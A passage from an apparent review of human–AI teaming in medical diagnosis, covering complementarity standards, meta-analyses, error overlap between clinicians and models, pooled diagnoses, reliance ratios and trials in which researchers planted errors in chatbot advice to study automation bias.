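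She has to pick correctly in more than 8 of those 28 cases to beat her own unaided score, and in more than 20 to beat the AI. If she tossed a coin each time, she would be right in about 14 and the team would score about 80. If she always picked correctly, the team would score 94. So in this example a coin toss is enough for weak complementarity, while strong complementarity requires her to be right in at least three-quarters of the disagreements.

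The requirement gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI were right on 26 of the 28 disputed cases and the clinician on 2, she would have to pick correctly in at least 27 to beat the AI, so she could make only one wrong pick.

This calculation leaves out some effects of conversation. A doctor and a chatbot may together reach a diagnosis that neither had proposed, which would correct some of the six cases that both got wrong. A doctor could also abandon an answer during the discussion that both had gotten right. The calculation also assumes that the doctor sees the AI's good answers. A doctor who types a short, vague question may never see the good answer that a full prompt would have produced, so she can't choose it over her own.

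A team that does worse than the AI alone must have missed cases that the AI would have got right, usually because the clinician rejected the AI's answer or never saw it. This is evidence against the premise that clinicians can tell whose answer is better, or against the assumption that the AI's best answer reaches them. It isn't evidence that the clinician has nothing to add, because even if she were never right when the AI was wrong, the team could match the AI, though not beat it, if she always deferred. How often clinicians and the AI fail on the same cases has to be measured separately.

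### Results across many studies

A few trials can't settle how often teams fall short, but *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. It included only experiments that reported numerical scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, it converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

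In the meta-analysis, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better member by 0.23. If a standard deviation is about 16 points, as Goh and colleagues assumed when planning their diagnostic trial, the average team would score about 10 points above the human alone and 4 points below the better member. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026) reports that people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies. Weak complementarity was therefore common, but strong complementarity was not the average result. The shortfall came from tasks in which people made decisions, such as diagnosis. On tasks in which people created something, such as text or images, teams did better on average than the better member.

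Most of those experiments used older AI that does not generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find, screen and read papers and extract the numbers. They found much the same pattern. As of October 2026, the results come from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) but fell short of the better member alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

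The second figure rests on far less evidence, because experiments no longer had to report a score for the AI alone and only 54 of the 451 did. The researchers flagged 8 of those 54 as outliers. Without them, the shortfall shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. Even a team that equals its better member can be expected to show some shortfall. When the human and the AI are about equally good, the higher of their two measured scores tends to be inflated by chance, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the team. This effect is largest in small experiments and seems unlikely to account for the whole gap.

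The results also varied widely. The researchers estimate that over 90% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI was better than the human, as one would expect, because people then have more to gain from its advice. Teams whose members handled different parts of the task also did better on both standards. But the researchers tested many such factors separately and describe these analyses as exploratory. They also checked the agents' work on samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

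Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, looked only at clinical settings, so their findings are more relevant to diagnosis. They analysed data from 52 studies and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity, their term for outperforming both the clinician and the AI. Clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first without it, and junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones.

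The finding about seniority is to be expected, because junior doctors make more errors for the AI to correct. But a team with a junior doctor can improve a lot from a low starting score and still do worse than both the AI alone and an unaided senior. The diagnostic trial of GPT-4 offers weak evidence for the same pattern. Scores rose by 3 points for doctors still in training and by half a point for fully trained ones, but neither gain is distinguishable from zero. The finding about simultaneous work needs more caution, because studies in which doctors see the AI's output from the start may also differ in their cases, readers or software. Only an experiment that randomises the order can separate these influences.

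The pooled evidence on language models in medicine is still limited. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared people with and without a model. Only two measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy in a way that could be pooled. The pooled estimate was that clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost any effect, including severe harm.

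Two studies that used combined scores for diagnosis and management showed a clearer average gain of 4.88 percentage points, with an interval from 0.65 to 9.12. But Wang and colleagues' prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. They found no overall difference in time. In documentation, models improved the quality of the writing, but factual error rates remained at about 26–36%. These errors were in written records, not diagnoses, though a false statement in a patient's notes can mislead the next doctor. In studies that also tested the model alone, the team did not always beat it.

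These three groups used different methods and largely different studies, and none found that teams usually beat their better member. The evidence for weak complementarity is much stronger, although the 2026 update found that smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can mean that unsuccessful small experiments went unpublished. Few of the pooled results come from the newest models. If those models are further ahead of doctors than GPT-4 was, teams will find the weak standard easier to meet and the strong one harder.

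### What a team should have to beat

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that teams lose to the AI alone. Gonzalez and colleagues take the strict view that people and AI should complement each other, because otherwise one could use either alone. In the example above, if the clinician settled each disagreement with a coin toss, the team would make 80 correct diagnoses per hundred patients, compared with 86 for the AI alone. Involving the clinician would therefore lead to six more wrong diagnoses. The same reasoning supports proposals to let AI decide some cases alone.

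Others think the fair comparison is with care as doctors now give it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that this comparison fits regulators' requirements for human oversight, and that contests between AI and physicians encourage the misleading idea that one should replace the other. This view is also supported by the fact that the AI in these trials wasn't really working alone. As in other vignette studies, clinicians had already gathered the findings, and the researchers had refined the prompt. Goh and colleagues warn against treating their result as support for diagnosis without a physician. GPT-4 scored 92% in their study when working from a doctor's finished notes, so the figure doesn't estimate how well a clinic would do without the doctor.

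This seems right for the many hospitals deciding whether to give their doctors a model. But a hospital that checked only for weak complementarity could miss that its doctors were failing to use most of what the model offered. Fraser therefore recommends getting all three scores, along with patients' outcomes where relevant. If the AI alone does better than the team, even a hospital that would never remove the doctor has reason to look at how the two work together.

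Teams may also have benefits other than accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study in which people and AI together screened cancer patients for possible enrolment in trials. These teams were as accurate as people who reviewed the records by hand, and they took much less time. They would fail both standards because they were no more accurate than people alone, but a hospital short of staff might still value them highly.

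Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that strong complementarity should count as one piece of evidence that a team works reliably, rather than as the standard on its own. They start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A patient can't check her own diagnosis, so her reason for accepting it is the reliability of the process behind it, here a clinician and an AI working together under a fixed procedure. If the team has repeatedly outperformed both members, that suggests neither would have been as reliable alone. Tests on the right kinds of patients, training for the clinicians and monitoring after each software update also count as evidence.

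Ferrario and colleagues show that a process can be reliable without strong complementarity. If an AI never makes a mistake, no team can beat it, yet a clinician who always defers to it will give excellent diagnoses. Strong complementarity also isn't enough to make a process reliable. If the clinician is right 30% of the time, the AI 35% and the team 40%, the team beats both members but is still wrong on most cases. The team can also do better on average but worse for one group of patients. And since the measure depends on knowing the correct diagnoses, it can be calculated only afterwards, so a doctor can't use it to decide whose diagnosis to trust for a current patient.

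They also object that the standard ignores the size and cost of an improvement, and they want researchers to aim for gains that justify their cost. Applied to accuracy, their remedy is to calculate the gain over the better member, *G* = *T* − max(*H*, *A*), and subtract the cost of achieving it, which gives *G* − *λc*. Here *c* is the cost, in minutes of staff time for example, and *λ* is the smallest improvement the institution would accept per unit of cost. Suppose the better member scores 86% and the team scores 89% but takes two extra minutes per case. The gain is 1.5 points per minute, which would satisfy a hospital that requires at least 1 point per minute but not one that requires 2. In the management trial, GPT-4 added about two minutes to each case and the team's average was no higher than the model's, so the extra time brought no gain over the better member.

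This approach suits a hospital's decisions better than a patient's. For a patient who wonders whether to believe a diagnosis, the most direct evidence is how often the team is right. She has more reason to believe a team that is right 95% of the time than one that is right 80% of the time, regardless of which team outperforms its own members. Complementarity matters more to the hospital, which has to decide whether the clinician, the AI or both should do the work. The hospital also chooses *λ*, and could set it low enough to justify almost any arrangement that brings some improvement. Ferrario and colleagues would require it to report and defend the value it chose.

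## Whether clinician and AI fail on the same cases

Suppose a clinician diagnoses 90 cases in 100 correctly, and her hospital can buy one of two AI models that are also right on 90. Model A is wrong on the same ten cases as she is, and model B is wrong on ten different ones. Model A can never give her a correct diagnosis that she hadn't already made. With model B, at least one of the two answers is always correct, so she could diagnose all 100 cases correctly if she always picked the right one. The models are equally accurate but differ in error overlap, which is how often the clinician and the AI are wrong on the same cases.

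*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that before adopting a language model, every hospital measure on its own cases how much the model's errors overlap with its clinicians' errors.

### The four-cell table

In their proposed audit, clinicians first record their diagnoses without the AI. Evaluators then run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both answers against the reference standard. Each case falls into one of four cells. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit of 1,000 cases:

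| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The AI's answer could correct the clinician's in the 80 cases that only she got wrong, but if she followed it in the 60 cases that only the AI got wrong, she would replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The double-fault rate is the share of cases that both get wrong, here 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%.

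Whether that is high depends on how often the two would be wrong together by chance. The clinician is wrong on 95 cases (9.5%) and the AI on 75 (7.5%). If their errors were independent, the AI would be wrong on 7.5% of the clinician's errors, for a double-fault rate of 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71%, or about seven cases. The actual rate is 2.1 times that. The AI is wrong on 16% of the cases the clinician misses, where she needs its help, but on only 7% of those she gets right.

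Amoei and colleagues also want hospitals to report a correlation coefficient. For this table it is only about 0.10, where 0 means no association, even though the clinician and AI share twice as many errors as chance would produce. Hospitals should publish the four counts as well, because a reader who saw only the coefficient might dismiss the overlap.

### The ceiling on choosing between two answers

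If the team's final answer is always either the clinician's or the AI's, the team can't be right when both are wrong. Its maximum accuracy is therefore 1 minus the double-fault rate, or 98.5% in the example. If the errors were independent, the maximum would be 99.3%.

The clinician alone scores 90.5% and the AI alone 92.5%, both well below the ceiling of 98.5%. How close the team gets to that ceiling depends on the 140 cases where exactly one of them is right. If the clinician picks the right answer in 100 of these, the team scores 94.5%. Of the 5.5 percentage points it loses, 4 come from her wrong choices and 1.5 from cases where both she and the AI are wrong.

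The more errors the clinician and AI share, the less room the team has to improve on the AI alone. Suppose each keeps the same accuracy, but both are wrong on 60 cases instead of 15. The AI alone is then wrong on 15 cases and the clinician alone on 35. The ceiling falls to 94%, only 1.5 points above the AI's accuracy. To beat the AI, the clinician would have to choose correctly in more than 35 of 50 disagreements (70%), compared with more than 80 of 140 (57%) in the original example.

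A team can still exceed the ceiling by reaching a diagnosis that neither member proposed. This is more likely when their wrong answers differ, because the disagreement gives the clinician a reason to look again. If both say pneumonia when the patient has a lung clot, their agreement may reassure the clinician. The four-cell table counts matching and differing wrong answers alike as shared errors, so an audit of written diagnoses should also record how often the wrong answers match. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, two wrong answers always match.

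*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) evaluates a rule that accepts an answer if a person and a machine agree on it and has a second person decide if they disagree. The rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among people and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions. Amoei and colleagues likewise recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. In their example, the second clinician would see at least 140 of the 1,000 cases. But if the first clinician and the AI gave the same wrong diagnosis in all 15 cases they both got wrong, the second clinician would see none of those cases.

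### Why a small audit can't settle the matter

Double faults are rare, so even 1,000 cases give an imprecise estimate of their rate. The 1.5% rate in the example has a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if its double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, here 0.86%. Even the lower end of the interval is just above that limit, so this model fails.

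It is much harder for a good model to pass when the whole interval must lie below the limit. With 1,000 cases, that requires two shared errors or fewer, but a pair with independent errors would average seven. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. Small audits also often miss bad models. If the true rate of shared errors were 1.5%, about half of 1,000-case audits would find too few to reject the model.

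Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases. In the first Kenyan study of AI Consult, grading 5,666 visits took 108 physicians. The errors that matter most are also the rarest. If a seriously harmful outcome occurs in 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 will include about ten, far too few to estimate how often the clinician and the AI both miss it. Software engineers face an extreme version of this problem. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when programs must almost never fail, experiments can't establish that they fail independently.

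If the experts who set the reference standard mislabel a case that both the clinician and the AI got right, the table records a shared error. Mislabelling 1% of cases at random would add about eight false double faults to the example's 15, and a larger sample wouldn't remove this bias.

If the interval includes the limit, Amoei and colleagues propose that the hospital judge more cases or restrict the model to certain kinds of patient. That seems sensible, but restricting the model requires knowing where the shared errors occur, and splitting a small sample by type of patient makes each estimate even less precise. Their proposal is also untested. As far as they know, nobody has published a four-cell table for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

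### Where shared errors come from

A clinician and an AI can miss the same cases more often than chance predicts because some cases are hard for both, even if nothing else links their errors. Suppose 90 cases in 100 are easy and each member misses 5% of them, while the other ten are hard and each member misses half. Within each group, the errors are independent. Each member then misses 9.5% of all cases. If their errors were also independent across all cases, both would miss the same case 0.9% of the time. The actual double-fault rate is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.7%, three times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the hard cases.

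The best-known demonstration comes from software, where engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having several people write the same program separately, running every version and accepting the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work, and ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs.

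Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot to check for 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

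Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove individual slips but leave shared misconceptions. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The result also comes from people solving the same problem from the same instructions. A clinician and a language model have less in common, so their errors might coincide less often.

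There are some reasons to expect clinicians and AI to fail on different cases. Amoei and colleagues point out that doctors make more errors when they are exhausted, and that they give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Language models invent facts, change their answers when the same findings are reordered, and can answer differently when asked the same question twice. A tired doctor won't necessarily err on the case where the order of the findings misleads the model. But language models learn largely from text that people wrote, and may pick up the habits of thought that mislead doctors. Both can also fix on a first impression, though not necessarily with the same patients.

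In one mammography study, cancers that were hard for radiologists to locate were also somewhat harder for AI to detect. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, fine-tuned two AI models on Australian mammograms and tested them on 856 cancers. Two radiologists had separately drawn boxes around each lesion, and the researchers treated disagreement between the boxes as a sign of difficulty. The better model detected 95.5% of cancers where the boxes nearly coincided and 90.8% where they differed most. For the other model, the figures were 93.2% and 87.5%.

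Jiang and colleagues also studied 729 women with cancer whose previous mammogram two radiologists had read as normal. A panel reviewed those earlier images and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have been acted on. The better model's sensitivity was 83% for these missed cancers and about 90% for the rest. Jiang and colleagues infer that AI could have identified over 82% of the missed cancers. This is doubtful, because the model also detected about 89% of the cancers that the panel couldn't see on the earlier images even when they knew where to look. The likeliest explanation is that the model was tested on the later images, on which the cancer had already been found. If so, the study supports the idea that the same cancers are harder for both radiologists and AI, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the misses AI would have prevented.

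Newer models also seem to fail on some of the same cases as physicians. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares physicians with five AI systems on 150 primary-care cases. One system, a clinical AI called Doctorina, put the wrong diagnosis first in 27 cases, and at least one of the four general-purpose models was right in 19 of those. All five systems were wrong in the other eight, and in seven of these every physician was wrong too, although the physicians were right about 57% of the time overall. A second model could therefore have corrected many of Doctorina's errors, but the physicians could have corrected few of the errors that all five systems made. However, eight cases is a small sample, and when everyone disagrees with the reference diagnosis, the reference may be wrong.

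### When a weaker partner still adds accuracy

A partner who is less accurate can still help if its errors are different enough. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how different they have to be when a statistical formula combines the two answers. In their model, each member gives every possible answer a hidden score. The correct answer tends to score higher, but random noise can push a wrong answer above it. A member's strength is the average score it gives the correct answer, measured in units of the noise. If the stronger member has strength *s*, the weaker has strength *w*, and their scores have correlation *ρ*, then the strength *r* of the pair is given by

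*r*² = (*s*² + *w*² − 2*ρsw*) / (1 − *ρ*²)

A higher *r* always means a more accurate pair. Subtracting *s*² from both sides gives the weaker partner's contribution:

*r*² − *s*² = (*w* − *ρs*)² / (1 − *ρ*²)

The weaker partner adds nothing when *w*/*s* = *ρ*. For example, a partner with 80% of the stronger member's strength adds nothing if the correlation is 0.8, but makes the pair 9% stronger than its better member if the correlation is 0.4. When *w*/*s* is below *ρ*, the pair can still gain in theory by subtracting the weaker member's scores to cancel noise that both share, but a doctor asking for a second opinion wouldn't do that. In practice, the weaker partner's relative strength has to exceed the correlation. Steyvers and colleagues show that this is also the condition under which a further rise in correlation makes the pair less accurate.

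A hospital could add a second clinician instead of an AI. According to Steyvers and colleagues, a human-machine pair is the best choice only if its *r* is higher than both a human pair's and a machine pair's. They estimated the correlations from an experiment in which 145 people and five image classifiers sorted 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, and about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers.

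With those values, a classifier needs about 79% of a person's strength to be as useful a partner as a second person. If the correlation between person and classifier were 0.6, the classifier would need 94%. By the same arithmetic, a machine that is far enough ahead of a person is better paired with a second machine than with that person. In the experiment, human-machine pairs did best only when the person and the classifier performed at fairly similar levels.

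These figures come from everyday photographs and older classifiers, so they don't give a cut-off for diagnosis. Researchers can estimate the correlation for other tasks, as *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* does for language models, using an adapted version of the same model. The general result is still relevant to medicine, because it means that when a doctor and an AI differ in accuracy, the less accurate one can still improve the other's diagnoses.

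### Pooling the answers of doctors and models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had already given 40,762 answers to these cases, many of them listing several diagnoses. The researchers gave the same cases to five models that newer ones have since replaced (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4) and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses in order.

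Software then matched each answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same diagnosis. The researchers pooled the answers using the rank-based points described earlier, multiplied by a weight that reflected how well each source had done on other cases. They set the weights on a fifth of the cases, measured accuracy on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one, because many had answered only a few cases.

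Pooling one physician's list with one model's gave better results than either list alone. Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, but adding a physician improved all five, the weakest most. Adding a physician also improved the pool of all five models, which by itself outperformed 85% of physicians. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Adding the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little too.

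Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to physicians and models making different kinds of errors. Physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the models did so in 34–54%. When a model missed it, a physician had listed it 30–38% of the time. These figures imply that both missed it in about 24–34% of cases, depending on the model, compared with the 17–26% expected if their errors were independent. The errors were therefore positively associated, even though the study supports complementarity. They still differed enough to be useful. With the best model, at least one of the two lists included the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases, compared with 66% for the model alone and 51% for the physician alone.

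The pooled list also benefited from variation among the wrong answers. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to rank the same wrong disease first than two models were. In a larger group, points for wrong diagnoses therefore tend to spread over many diseases, while points for the correct one accumulate. Open-ended diagnosis has this advantage over yes-or-no readings of images.

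The gains would probably be smaller in a clinic, and Zöller and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound. The platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value, which leaves out many of the simple problems that doctors see every day.

No physician in the study saw a model's answer. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, describes the groups as simulated. A doctor who reads the AI's list may adopt its mistakes, and her answer is then no longer independent of the AI's. The formula's weights also came from hundreds of cases with known answers, whereas a doctor has to decide how much weight to give the model, often without learning whether its earlier advice was right.

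A physician, unlike the formula, can also notice that the model has overlooked a test result, or examine the patient again. But in the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored far below the model alone. GPT-4 was also one of the models that improved when Zöller and colleagues added a physician's list. The two studies used different cases and scoring, so the contrast is only suggestive. Zöller and colleagues propose testing this directly by showing the pooled list to the physician responsible for the case and measuring whether her final diagnosis improves.

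## Following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong

When a doctor's diagnosis differs from an AI's, she has no fixed formula for combining the two and must decide whether to switch. Her reliance is appropriate if she follows the AI when it is right and keeps to her own judgment when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

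Automation bias, a common explanation for over-reliance, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when one's own judgment or the evidence should have corrected it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and it was present in medicine long before chatbots. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the result was unnecessary drug treatment. But even a careful, unbiased doctor may accept a wrong suggestion if nothing in the record contradicts it.

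### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a clinician feels about an AI, and reliance is what she does with its advice. A doctor on a night shift may distrust a chatbot but follow it because no colleague is free, or she may think highly of it and never use it.

Asking people how much they trust an AI gives only a rough idea of how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

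Even an accurate measure of reliance doesn't show whether the advice was right. A doctor who follows the AI on every patient relies on it completely, which is appropriate only if the AI never errs. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. Twenty of them recruited novices, so most of the evidence on appropriate reliance comes from people with no expertise in the task.

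### Two ratios and the team's accuracy

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 that separate a clinician's use of good advice from her resistance to bad advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which she ends up with the right answer.
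- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which she keeps the right answer.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a clinician who always made the right choice would score 1 on each. In the invented before-and-after record of 100 cases, the clinician accepted 14 of the AI's 20 good corrections and kept 12 of the 20 correct diagnoses that the AI disputed, so her RAIR was 0.7 and her RSR was 0.6. The other clinician in that example kept every correct diagnosis but accepted only seven of the 20 good corrections, for an RAIR of 0.35 and an RSR of 1.

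Neither ratio includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that such cases don't clearly show whether the person relied on the AI, since she may have ignored it. The ratios also leave out cases where both were wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares this with an older scheme that counts a wrong final answer in those cases as over-reliance. Two studies that use different schemes may therefore report different amounts of over-reliance from the same decisions.

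If agreed answers stand and cases that both got wrong stay wrong, the two ratios determine the team's accuracy:

team accuracy = both right + (only clinician wrong × RAIR) + (only AI wrong × RSR)

In the invented audit of 1,000 cases, both were right on 84.5%, only the clinician was wrong on 8% and only the AI was wrong on 6%. The clinician alone scored 90.5% and the AI alone 92.5%. The team's score depends on how she handles the remaining disagreements:

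| How the clinician handles disagreements | RAIR | RSR | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 1 | 90.5% |
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 92.5% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 91.5% |
| Accepts 60% of good corrections, keeps half of her disputed correct answers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 92.3% |
| Accepts 90% of good corrections, keeps half of her disputed correct answers | 0.9 | 0.5 | 94.7% |
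| Always chooses correctly | 1 | 1 | 98.5% |

With an RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.5, the team is more accurate than the clinician alone but slightly less accurate than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the clinician must keep more of her own correct diagnoses when the AI is wrong (6 × RSR) than she rejects of the AI's correct diagnoses when she is wrong (8 × (1 − RAIR)). If her RSR is 0.5, her RAIR must be above 0.625.

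The sum of the two ratios shows whether a clinician can tell good advice from bad. If she follows the AI in a random 60% of disagreements, her RAIR is 0.6 and her RSR is 0.4. At any other percentage, the ratios still add up to 1, and the team's accuracy falls between its members'. The team can beat both members only if the sum is above 1. The clinician with ratios of 0.6 and 0.5 is only slightly better than chance at judging the AI's advice, although her team's accuracy of 92.3% looks high.

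An RSR of 0.5 may not be unusually low. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who received advice without explanations correctly overrode it in 40% of the trials where it was wrong. That isn't quite an RSR, because some participants might have been wrong without the AI too.

*Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that Schemmer and colleagues call a pair of ratios appropriate only if the team outperforms both members. By that definition, an RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.5 count as appropriate in this example, even though the clinician gives up half of the correct diagnoses that the AI disputes. A hospital would learn more from the two ratios than from whether they count as appropriate.

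The formula can also be slightly off. It gives 76 correct diagnoses for the first clinician in the before-and-after record, but she got 77 because she corrected one case that she and the AI had both got wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing in trivia tournaments, where teams of people and AI systems found the right answer in 5.5% of cases that neither had right at first.

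A bigger practical problem is that few cases are relevant. If a clinician's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong in 6% of cases, a study of 100 cases has about six from which to estimate her RSR. If she keeps the right answer in three of them, her true RSR could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.88.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, raise the more basic objection that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians. A sepsis alert that a doctor rightly dismisses may still prompt her to look at the patient again and notice a different problem. RAIR and RSR would not capture that benefit. They suit the narrower task of finding out whether a team loses accuracy by rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice.

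### A trial with planted errors

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 to test how physicians respond to bad advice from an AI. They report it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered prompting and how to evaluate a model's answers. Each had 75 minutes for six clinical vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual resources. Half of the physicians were offered the recommendations unaltered. The other half were offered a version in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

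According to the registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes one of them. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation proposed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, that the physicians had never been given. A doctor could have caught the error from the antibodies or the missing test.

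In Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They followed a scoring scheme set before the trial began, which gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the top choice and the next steps. Participating physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%.

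Qazi and colleagues give the main result as a difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint), but the averages differ by 11.6. The 14.0 is an adjusted estimate from a statistical model. Such models usually allow for differences between doctors and between cases, and with 22 doctors in each group, chance differences in ability could easily shift the result by a few points. The top-choice score, which gave half credit for a reasonable alternative, shows a similar discrepancy. It was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.4 points, while the adjusted gap was 18.3.

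The loss on the flawed cases was probably much larger than either figure, because the averages cover all six cases and only three had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the 11.6-point difference corresponds to about 23 points per flawed case. Many physicians may also never have read the planted errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT. Scores varied more in the group with flawed advice (standard deviation 30.5 points, versus 19.7), as one would expect if the errors badly misled some doctors and had no effect on others.

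It is harder to say how much of this loss was automation bias, because neither group worked without AI advice. Suppose doctors score 75% without help and 85% with correct advice. Doctors who spotted the planted errors and relied on their own judgment would score 75%, which is 10 points below the group with correct advice, even though they weren't misled. Part of the 23-point loss may therefore be the missing benefit of correct advice. Bihorac also describes an American trial by Jabbour and colleagues that did measure from an unaided baseline, in which systematically biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Everyone in the Pakistani trial took the course, so it also can't show whether the training helped.

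The same team has since run a trial in which 72 physicians, who had also had AI training, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, every physician was offered flawed advice on three of six vignettes. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

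This suggests that a warning about a specific case can help, but testing with planted errors may make such a warning look more effective than it is. The researchers added these errors to the model's answers, so other models would have a good chance of noticing them. When a model makes a genuine mistake, other models may make it too, and the light could then be green for a wrong diagnosis.

### Whether a colleague would mislead doctors as much

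Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling this effect automation bias, arguing that wrong information from a colleague misleads doctors in the same way. If a neurologist had told the physicians that the woman's electromyogram pointed to ALS, many might have accepted that too.

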